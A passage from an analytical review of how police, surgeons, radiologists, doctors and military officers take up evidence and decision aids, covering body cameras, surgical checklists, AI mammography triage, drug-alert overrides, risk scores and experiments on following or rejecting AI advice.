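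The 71 per cent increase is also hard to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that switching on a camera in the middle of an argument angers the suspect, which could explain it. Their other suggestion, that officers switched the camera on when an encounter was already turning violent, would explain why the recordings contain a lot of force, but not why camera shifts had more force in total than shifts without cameras. A change in reporting could also explain the increase, since officers reported their own use of force and may have been less willing to leave out an incident that was on video.

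Later reviews have not settled the question. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance describes a review of 30 studies, which found that cameras had little effect on most behaviour but that limiting officers' discretion over recording might reduce force. The Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research group, cites a more recent estimate of a 9.6 per cent average reduction but attributes it mainly to one study with a large effect. A police force could test whether limiting discretion helps by randomly assigning some officers to record everything and others to decide for themselves.

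### The surgical checklist in three settings

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States, each with a local team to introduce it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, which the provincial government required to publish how often they used a checklist. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) studied American veterans' hospitals that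 combined checklist-guided briefings with team training.

| Hospitals | What staff received | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight countries (Haynes) | Checklist, introduced by a local team | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario (Urbach) | Checklist, with compulsory public reporting | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| US veterans, trained (Neily) | Briefings with checklists, plus team training | 1.7% | 1.4% |
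| US veterans, not yet trained (Neily) | No team training yet | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The studies covered different mixes of operations, so changes in their death and complication rates are more comparable than the rates themselves. Ontario's small fall in deaths was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed. The Ontario study included more than 200,000 operations, enough to rule out anything like the near-halving of deaths in the first trial. Its margin of error still allowed for a reduction of up to about 20 per cent in the odds of death.

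Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that Ontario's staff had probably not really used the checklist. Hospitals had reported almost complete compliance, but much of it could have been ritual. Alternatively, teams may have used the checklist properly and gained little because they were already taking most of its precautions. Nobody watched enough operations to tell which explanation was right.

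The first trial may also have overstated the benefit. It compared each hospital with its own past, so any other improvement during the year would have been credited to the checklist. Teams completed all six tracked safety steps for 34 per cent of patients beforehand and only 57 per cent afterwards. That increase seems too small to explain a near-halving of deaths, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were collecting data.

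The veterans' hospitals did more to change how surgical teams worked. They closed operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together, then coached them by telephone for a year. Deaths fell by 18 per cent in the 74 trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the 34 still waiting for training. Hospitals with more months of training also improved more. However, Neily and colleagues did not randomise the order of training, and the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate and ended level with the others. Some of their improvement may have been the return to normal that tends to follow an unusually bad year. The study supports the idea that a checklist needs a team willing to speak up, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in deaths came from the checklist.

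### Mammography: changing who reads the scan

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI first scored each scan for risk. Scans with a low or moderate score went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

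These percentages compare cancers found at screening with all cancers, including those that appeared before the next screening was due:

with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5 per cent

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8 per cent

The two groups were almost equal in size, and the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings, a 12 per cent reduction that was not statistically significant. The remaining extra cancers may be ones that a later screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm. The trial shows that the new system finds more cancer with less work, but it has not yet shown whether the system saves lives.

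Intention-to-treat analysis causes much less trouble here than in Shreveport or Chicago, because the AI sorted the scans before anyone started reading them. Radiologists could disagree with it about a scan but did not have to decide whether to let it do the sorting. In the American hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, AI gave radiologists an extra result to consider, and two of the three departments did not incorporate it into their decisions. Shreveport's maps likewise gave officers extra information, although the more active command there did change the working day by freeing its patrol cars from calls. Requiring a camera to stay on throughout every encounter similarly removes a decision that an officer would otherwise make dozens of times a week.

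Building a tool into the workflow doesn't guarantee that people will use it properly. Ontario's checklist was a compulsory step in every operation, but a team can recite the items without listening to the answers. Sorting the scans was harder to reduce to a ritual because it required nothing extra from the radiologists. It also saved them time, so Lipsky's theory would predict that they'd welcome it however the hospital had introduced it. They still saw the AI's scores and marks, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting and how much from the advice. A further trial could separate the two by sorting the scans in the same way but hiding the scores and marks from half the radiologists.

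The new workflow also removes the safeguard of a second reading when the AI gives a scan a low score. If the AI has missed a cancer, the only radiologist who reads the scan may search less carefully after seeing the score. A decline in the AI's accuracy, perhaps after a hospital changes its scanners, could then harm patients even if every radiologist follows the guidance.

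## What practitioners report and what records show

Field trials usually follow a few districts or hospitals for a few months. Surveys and routine records cover many more people, but both have gaps. Officers can explain in a survey why they distrust a tool, but they may describe their own conduct inaccurately. A prescribing system can log every alert that a doctor dismisses, but the log rarely contains the doctor's real reason.

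### Police attitudes to research

Palmer, Kirby and Phythian, in *Assessing the appetite for Evidence Based Policing*, analysed questionnaires from 428 officers and 197 civilian staff in a large British force. Most recognised the term "evidence-based policing", but far fewer read any of the evidence. Sixty per cent of constables had not looked at any academic publications in the previous six months, compared with 40 per cent of higher-ranking officers.

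Constables were also more sceptical. Twenty-nine per cent strongly agreed that experience matters more than expert opinion, against 11 per cent of higher ranks, and 20 per cent strongly agreed that new ideas are usually fads, against 8 per cent. Superintendents were the keenest on research, but only 12 answered, of whom eight strongly favoured working with researchers. Superintendents were also the most likely to have been trained to judge whether a tactic works, and this training may explain their enthusiasm just as well as their rank does.

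Comparing civilians with officers is a rough test of occupational culture, because the civilians had the same employer but had not learned the job on patrol. They were less likely than officers to dismiss new ideas as fads, and more willing to withhold a tactic from one area so that the force could measure its effect. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they weighed research against experience, where police culture should matter most. They also differed in age, sex and length of service. The survey therefore gives the cultural explanation only modest support.

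Police can be enthusiastic about research and still use it badly. Palmer and colleagues report that British forces based training on the claim that victims of domestic abuse suffer an average of 35 assaults before telling anyone. The 1979 Canadian study cited for this claim contained no such finding.

In Western Australia, Cherney and colleagues asked police officers how much daily decisions should depend on science and how much on experience. Fifty-five per cent gave most of the weight to science and 8 per cent to experience. Yet 61 per cent said they decide what to do about a policing problem by using tactics that have worked for them before, and only 7 per cent said they usually or always adapted research findings to inform decisions. Commissioned officers had a higher opinion of academic research than other ranks but did not report using research significantly more often. Only 54 commissioned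 officers answered the survey, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The same officers were very willing to try new tactics but much less willing to test them properly. Fifty-eight per cent had little or no willingness to toss a coin to decide which areas would get a tactic, although this is a simple way to make a fair comparison. Eighty per cent disagreed that their force encouraged risk-taking without punishing mistakes. An officer who expects punishment for a failed experiment has good reason to stick to familiar methods, whatever colleagues believe about science.

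Officers who call new ideas fads may also be accurately describing how their force treats such ideas. Huey, Blaskovits and colleagues (2017) surveyed staff in seven Canadian forces for *To what extent do Canadian police professionals believe that their agencies are...* and analysed 353 answers to an open question about how well their force had introduced new strategies. Forty-five per cent reported limited success, 27 per cent general success and 20 per cent general failure. Many described strategies that their force had abandoned because they did not work at once, staff ran short or a senior supporter moved on. Some blamed resistance from senior leaders. One officer said that leaders had ignored hot-spot analysis despite published research and successful pilot projects.

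Fewer than 10 per cent of staff replied in each of these forces, and people with a grievance may have written more. But if the accounts are even roughly right, a constable who waits for the latest tactic to go away has good reason to expect that it will.

*Reducing Officers' Resistance to Evidence-Based Policing* (Kuen, 2025) surveyed South Korean officers about self-legitimacy, their confidence in their own authority. Officers with more of this confidence were less resistant to evidence-based policing. Kuen's analysis suggests that supportive supervisors reduce resistance partly by raising this confidence, while cynicism about change increases resistance partly by lowering it. This is plausible, since an officer who feels secure has less to fear from research that questions current practice. But an association between survey answers does not show which attitude came first, and officers who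 express resistance in a questionnaire may not resist on patrol.

### Trust in AI at the US war colleges

People often can't say how much weight they give to accuracy, legality or human control, and some say whatever sounds respectable. A conjoint experiment reduces both problems. Researchers invent options with randomly varied features, ask people to rate each option as a whole, and calculate how much each feature changed the ratings.

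Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this method with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. In October 2023 the officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer rated nine scenarios on a five-point scale of trust. The scenarios varied in nine features:

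- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or gathering intelligence
- precision
- how much control humans kept
- civilian deaths
- soldiers' lives saved
- contribution to the mission
- regulation
- which other country had adopted the technology

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Scenarios with full autonomy averaged 0.59 and those with shared control averaged 0.68. The other eight features varied at random and should largely balance out between the two groups, so the difference of 0.09 estimates the effect of autonomy. On the original five-point scale, this is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 points. The table gives the main effects.

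| Change in the scenario | Change in trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: lowest to highest | −0.31 |
| Precision: moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Control: shared to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Regulation: none to international | +0.09 |
| Purpose: strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +0.05 |

Neither the platform nor the other country's identity made a clear difference, even when that country was China or Russia. Average trust was almost the same under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67), although Lushenko emphasises the latter. Officers seem to have cared more about whether the technology was regulated than about who regulated it.

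These officers did not trust AI automatically, contrary to what some writers on military technology assume. They made distinctions that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would support. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An operator who acted on that view would show algorithm aversion when the AI was right.

However, judgment was easier in the scenarios than it would be in war. Officers read how many civilians had died before deciding how much they trusted the technology, while an operator has to decide before knowing the result. The scenarios also did not mention advice to commanders, although Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he presented the same survey as evidence about trust on the battlefield. He argues that attitudes probably carry over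 between the two settings, but the experiment did not test this.

The sample was small. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, and Lushenko did not choose them to represent the armed forces. He also surveyed nearly 500 officer cadets, who trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. If that difference lasts, the officers who write the rules may be more cautious than the junior officers who will use the tools. But cadets may change their minds with experience, and neither group had to act on its answers.

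### What doctors use AI for

In an American Medical Association survey of 1,183 doctors in late 2024, 66 per cent said they used some form of AI at work, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Thirty-five per cent were more enthusiastic than concerned about it, and 25 per cent were the reverse. Twenty-one per cent used it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, but only 12 per cent used it to help with a diagnosis.

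Abbott's theory predicts this pattern, because paperwork doesn't threaten a doctor's control over diagnosis. The pattern could also have arisen because hospitals had bought more tools for paperwork, or because those tools worked better. The survey could not show what doctors did when an AI's diagnosis differed from their own. Drug safety alerts have produced a much longer record of how doctors respond to disagreement.

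### How often doctors override drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or an interaction with another drug. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* notes that clinicians tend to prefer automatic alerts to tools in which they must look up interactions themselves. Yet they override up to 90 per cent of interaction alerts.

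Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts, though reviews differ on the average rate. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and calculated an average of 90 per cent. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated 80 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 per cent.

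To check whether doctors were right to override alerts, researchers have pharmacists or other clinicians read patients' records and compare each override with published guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies of several kinds of alert. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29 per cent in one study to 100 per cent in another.

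One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, examined outpatient prescriptions and shows how little one can learn from an override rate alone. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate. For kidney alerts, this is 78 × 0.88 = 69.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
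|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |

Doctors overrode the first three kinds of alert at almost the same rate, but inappropriate overrides were eleven times as common for kidney alerts as for allergy alerts. More than half of interaction alerts ended in an inappropriate override, although their override rate was the lowest and a hospital manager might have taken that as a sign of good practice.

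Allergy alerts are often false alarms because the patient's record is out of date or the patient has already taken the drug safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a way to find such alerts by checking which drugs the patient has received before. Removing them would lower the override rate without changing any doctor's behaviour.

The reviewers' judgments also have weaknesses. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but studies used different criteria, and the share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts they judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. One of the most common reasons doctors gave was "will monitor". A reviewer may accept that reason if guidelines recommend monitoring, but a doctor can select it from a menu in a second, and doing so may be ritual compliance. To find out, reviewers need to check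 whether the doctor then ordered the blood test. Studies that examine only overrides also miss cases in which a doctor follows a wrong alert and withholds a drug that the patient needs.

### What an override can mean

Doctors who override an alert aren't always rejecting its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease in 742 of 1,243 cases, or 60 per cent. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing treatment, if the doctor takes them. Some doctors wrote that they were leaving the decision to another physician, which may be good teamwork or may mean that nobody acts.

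Differences between specialties can look like differences in culture. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients who are genetically slow to clear them. Emergency doctors overrode 4 per cent of the alerts, family and general internal doctors 52 per cent, and rheumatologists 57 per cent. Rheumatologists prescribe these drugs routinely and might resent a computer's advice about them.

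But the patient's history made an even larger difference. Doctors overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts, or 60 per cent, for patients who had received such a drug before. That leaves 37 overrides among the other 949 alerts, or 4 per cent. Rheumatologists probably see more patients who already take these painkillers than emergency doctors do. The published figures don't divide each specialty's patients by previous use, so it is unclear how much of the difference between specialties previous use explains. Previous use also doesn't prove that an override was right, since a patient can take a drug for years before it causes bleeding.

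The design of an alert also affects how often doctors override it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, while its warnings stopped 54 per cent and its reminders 1 per cent. The hospital reserved mandatory alerts for the most serious problems, so doctors might have changed more of those prescriptions anyway. Even so, differences this large make it hard to treat an override rate as a measure of doctors' attitudes.

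It is also unclear how much patients gain when doctors follow more alerts. Only five of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed patient outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found eight controlled comparisons in a search up to the end of 2024 and described the software's effect on patient outcomes as unproven. A hospital that makes alerts harder to override may therefore improve its compliance figures without making patients safer.

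### Domestic violence scores in Spain and Britain

Doctors override most drug alerts, but Spanish police rarely change the scores they receive from VioGén, a program that assesses the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer completes a form about the abuse, the man's behaviour and the woman's circumstances. In the version that auditors examined, the program assigned one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, which determined how much protection the police offered. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. The Éticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in about 95 per cent of cases. Spanish officials gave the *New York Times* the same figure in 2024.

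This may well be over-reliance. Raising a score commits busy colleagues to extra protection, and an officer who leaves it alone can partly blame the program if the woman is harmed. But VioGén calculates the score from officers' answers, so their judgment has already affected it. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may describe the threats as more serious on the form and then have no reason to change the score. The 95 per cent figure counts such officers together with any who never thought about the case.

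The *New York Times* also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. This figure is alarming but does not show that the scores are useless, because most women in the system receive one of the two lowest levels. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 85,000 of 100,000 women had low or negligible scores and that the 98 killings all occurred in this group of 100,000:

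low or negligible score: 55 ÷ 85,000 = 0.6 killings per 1,000 women

higher score: 43 ÷ 15,000 = 2.9 killings per 1,000 women

The higher scores would then identify women at more than four times the risk, even though most of those killed had low scores. Police protection also complicates the comparison, because when a high score leads officers to prevent a killing, the score will look like a false alarm. To judge the 95 per cent figure, researchers would need to know how often officers had information that should have changed a low score, and what happened when they acted on it.

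From 2009, most police forces in England and Wales adopted a different arrangement. Officers ask the victim the 27 questions on the DASH checklist, which covers domestic abuse, stalking and honour-based violence, and then decide for themselves whether the risk is standard, medium or high, with no calculated grade to override. In a study for the College of Policing, the professional body for police, Robinson, Myhill and colleagues (2016) found that officers applied the checklist inconsistently. They tended to focus on physical violence and pay less attention to coercive control, a pattern of threats, isolation and surveillance.

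Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared officers' grades with later violence in records from Greater Manchester Police. The grades were less accurate than a simple rule that predicted every case from the overall rate of further violence. When most victims report no further violence, such a rule can be accurate without identifying anyone to protect, so accuracy alone is a poor way to judge DASH. The stronger evidence is that a statistical model based on two years of criminal records predicted violence better than one based on the checklist answers, and adding the answers to the first model improved its predictions very little.

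This could be tool failure, because the questions may be poor predictors, or implementation failure, because officers may not have asked them properly. Researchers can't distinguish the two from the records, which contain only the answers officers wrote down. The College of Policing has since developed another form, DARA, with more emphasis on coercive control.

Spanish officers leave nearly every VioGén score unchanged, which a general police hostility to outside tools can't explain. The design of the task probably matters more. VioGén gives officers a default that takes effort to change, while DASH requires them to make a judgment every time. The comparison can't prove this, because Spain and Britain also differ in their laws, training and police organisation. But it suggests a problem for the war college officers who wanted humans to share control, since someone with the formal power to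 change a result may hardly ever use it.

### Sleep rules on US Navy ships

The US Navy had trouble getting sailors to sleep enough, even with strong evidence and orders to change practice. In 2017 two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Later that year the Navy ordered captains to schedule watches on a 24-hour cycle, so that sailors could sleep at regular times, and to give them the chance to sleep about seven hours. Decades of research had shown that tired people react more slowly and make worse decisions, and the Naval Postgraduate School had tested different watch schedules at sea.

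In *Navy Readiness* (2021), GAO found that ships followed the policy inconsistently. Only 14 per cent of the officers surveyed were getting enough sleep, and 67 per cent slept five hours or less a day. These figures are the officers' own estimates, but small errors of memory probably don't explain such short sleep.

The Navy's own review of the collisions had criticised a "can-do" culture in which crews accepted tasks they were not ready for. Officers who had built their careers on long hours might well see tiredness as part of the job. But many ships also had too few people. GAO found that the shortage of enlisted sailors, measured against the number the Navy said its ships needed, grew from about 8 per cent in 2016 to 15 per cent in 2020.

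An earlier GAO audit, from 2017, cited a Navy study in which sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, when the Navy had planned for 80. That left them 8.6 hours a day for everything else. If they had slept for seven, they would have had about an hour and a half for meals, washing and free time. To obey the later policy under those conditions, a captain would have had to cut the work or find more sailors, but a captain usually controls neither the ship's mission nor the size of its crew.

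Habit probably made matters worse, since a captain can sometimes choose a better watch schedule without extra crew. Comparing ships could show how much. If crews on fully staffed ships still kept their old schedules and slept badly, habit would be the better explanation. If sleep improved mainly where crews were larger, lectures about the value of rest would achieve little. GAO urged the Navy to collect better and more timely information on fatigue. Without it, commanders could not make this comparison or know whether anyone was following the policy.

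## Controlled experiments on following AI advice

In an experiment, researchers can choose problems with known answers and decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so they can tell whether a participant was right to disagree with the aid. They can't tell this from an override log unless somebody later establishes the correct answer. Researchers can also remove workplace pressures, such as waiting patients, a sergeant or arrest figures, and see how people treat advice without them.

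### Judging twice

In the usual design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the aid's answer, and then keeps or changes the first answer. Following the advice can correct a participant's mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Trials in which the aid agrees with the participant show little about trust.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this design to test CORA, a program that searches medical texts and answers questions about skin disease with citations. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each, and their average accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent alone to 82.6 per cent with CORA. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 48 it was the other way round:

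doctors who accepted correct advice: 110 ÷ 171 = 64 per cent

doctors who resisted wrong advice: 31 ÷ 48 = 65 per cent

The doctors were only moderately good at accepting right advice and at rejecting wrong advice. They gained overall because CORA gave them many more chances to correct a mistake than to abandon a right answer. At the same rates, with 100 chances of each kind, they would have corrected 64 mistakes and abandoned 35 right answers. Many experimenters make half the advice wrong, so they probably measure more harm than the same habits would cause with a better aid.

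### West Point cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave such a test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people who had taken the same test in 2022, when Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The 702 were those who had attended university and were no older than 25.

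Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct, and varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

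The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

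The last row shows higher figures than the second because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. The second row's 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all rounds, including those with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. About half the advice was wrong by design, so counting only those rounds should roughly double the percentages, to 7.8 and 18.0. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gave slightly different figures because it also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

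The same arithmetic casts doubt on the third row. If about half the advice was correct, the row would mean that both groups rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. The number of rounds supports this reading. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds with AI advice, whether or not it matched their first answer. This is close to the 516 in the table. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's first answer, but they still conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. To establish that, they would need to count only the rounds in which the participant and the aid disagreed.

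The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer the guess to a recommendation. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five untimed rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Another problem is that the tests were three years apart, and people may have become more or less willing to believe an algorithm once chatbots were in everyday use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI had changed little. The first point is reasonable, but it does not rule out a change in willingness to believe an algorithm. The cadets were also all at one American academy, and fewer than half of those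 invited took part.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including teaching about AI, made the cadets more careful. Yet in the analysis that controlled for other factors, participants who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Giving the same test to new and final-year cadets in the same month would better measure what West Point teaches them.

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the source had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was unfinished. For the public the figures were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army that tests its equipment honestly. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Official assurances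 could therefore make officers rely more on a bad system as easily as on a good one.

### Decisions to use force

In *Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky gave Israeli military personnel a task closer to a decision about killing than identifying an aircraft on a screen. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 participants, who judged proposed strikes based on information from either the aid or human intelligence officers.

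Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from humans than when it came from AI, particularly when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed this difference. The senior American officers in Lushenko's survey also trusted AI less as civilian deaths rose.

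These results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. It is less clear that they show algorithm aversion in the sense of rejecting good advice, because a proposed strike has no answer key like the one for the aircraft. Personnel who suspect that the aid makes more mistakes than an intelligence officer may be right. The central question in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* is whether personnel would defer more to AI or to human analysts. An officer who approved almost every strike from either source would show no special deference to AI, but could still be checking the recommendations too little.

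The security writer Schneier (2026) posted the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*. One commenter contrasted it with press reports of operators in Gaza approving targets in as little as 20 seconds, and wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. They may have, and they were also not fighting a war when they made their decisions.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an Australian simulation in which 81 trainee officers decided for themselves whether to fire. Each trainee controlled a remote gun with a mouse to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. They each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, or with a camera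 or phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those of object-recognition software that were sometimes wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The trainees had room to improve, because in one series of clips they did much worse when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. A trustworthy label reading "camera" might have prevented some of those mistakes.

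The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, as official guidance on decision aids typically does. This warning may have led the trainees to disregard the labels altogether. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust their own eyes over second-hand information. In either case, the trainees avoided being misled by wrong labels but lost any help that correct ones could have given.

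### Police officers who already agreed

The nearest police equivalent is a Dutch experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 street-level officers three written scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes, and the officers chose which of two locations to go to. The researchers varied whether the recommendation matched the officer's intuitive professional judgment and whether it came with an explanation.

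Officers trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with what they already thought. In such cases the aid changes nothing except perhaps the officer's confidence. Selten and colleagues note that this tendency could protect the public from faulty AI but would also prevent a fair system from correcting an officer's biases. Their experiment could not show which effect is larger, because it varied whether the advice matched the officer's judgment, not whether it was correct.

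This resembles the Philadelphia officers' insistence that they knew where to patrol, but here the officers had no colleagues listening and no calls waiting. They may have brought the belief from the job. But preferring one's own judgment is not unique to police, since the Australian trainees seem to have done the same. Researchers would also need to test civilians with no police experience before attributing the preference to police culture.

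People's reactions to algorithms can also depend on recent events. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran two experiments with citizens and a third with 1,345 civil servants. They found no automation bias in any of the three. The civil servants also did not show selective adherence, which means following an algorithm when it confirms one's stereotypes. A scandal had broken shortly before over public authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the same civil servants might have responded differently a year earlier, or might do so once memories of the scandal fade.

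### Why accurate advice did not help radiologists

Doctors have taken part in more of these experiments than police officers or soldiers. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the image alone, or with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinions of five experienced chest specialists.

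The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet giving them its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, while giving them clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based partly on the same image.

An invented example shows why treating the two opinions as independent does harm. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a 31 per cent chance. The AI then flags the disease too. If the AI has found separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise fourfold again:

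(1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 4 = 16 to 9, or a 64 per cent chance

If the AI has only reacted to the same shadow, it has added no information and the chance is still 31 per cent. A radiologist who partly discounts the AI might double the odds, to 8 to 9, or 47 per cent. That estimate is too low if the AI detected something new and too high if it did not. A doctor can therefore give an accurate aid too little weight in general and still rely on it too much in a particular case.

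This helps explain why the AI's estimates improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The estimates also improved accuracy when the radiologists were uncertain and reduced it when they were confident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's estimates with their own information better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The Swedish mammography trial went partway toward this by using AI to set how many radiologists read each scan, but every scan still had a human reader who could see the AI's score.

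The three American radiology departments that Lebovitz and colleagues observed differed in whether they found a way to investigate surprising results. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also struggled to work out what the AI's number added to their own reading, but they had no department in which to develop such a method. Their failure to benefit from good advice can be explained without professional rivalry or a rule against using AI.

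### Doctors given faulty advice

Radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight, but doctors can be much more trusting of a fluent written answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations contained no errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

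Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large:

14 ÷ (3 ÷ 6) = 28 percentage points

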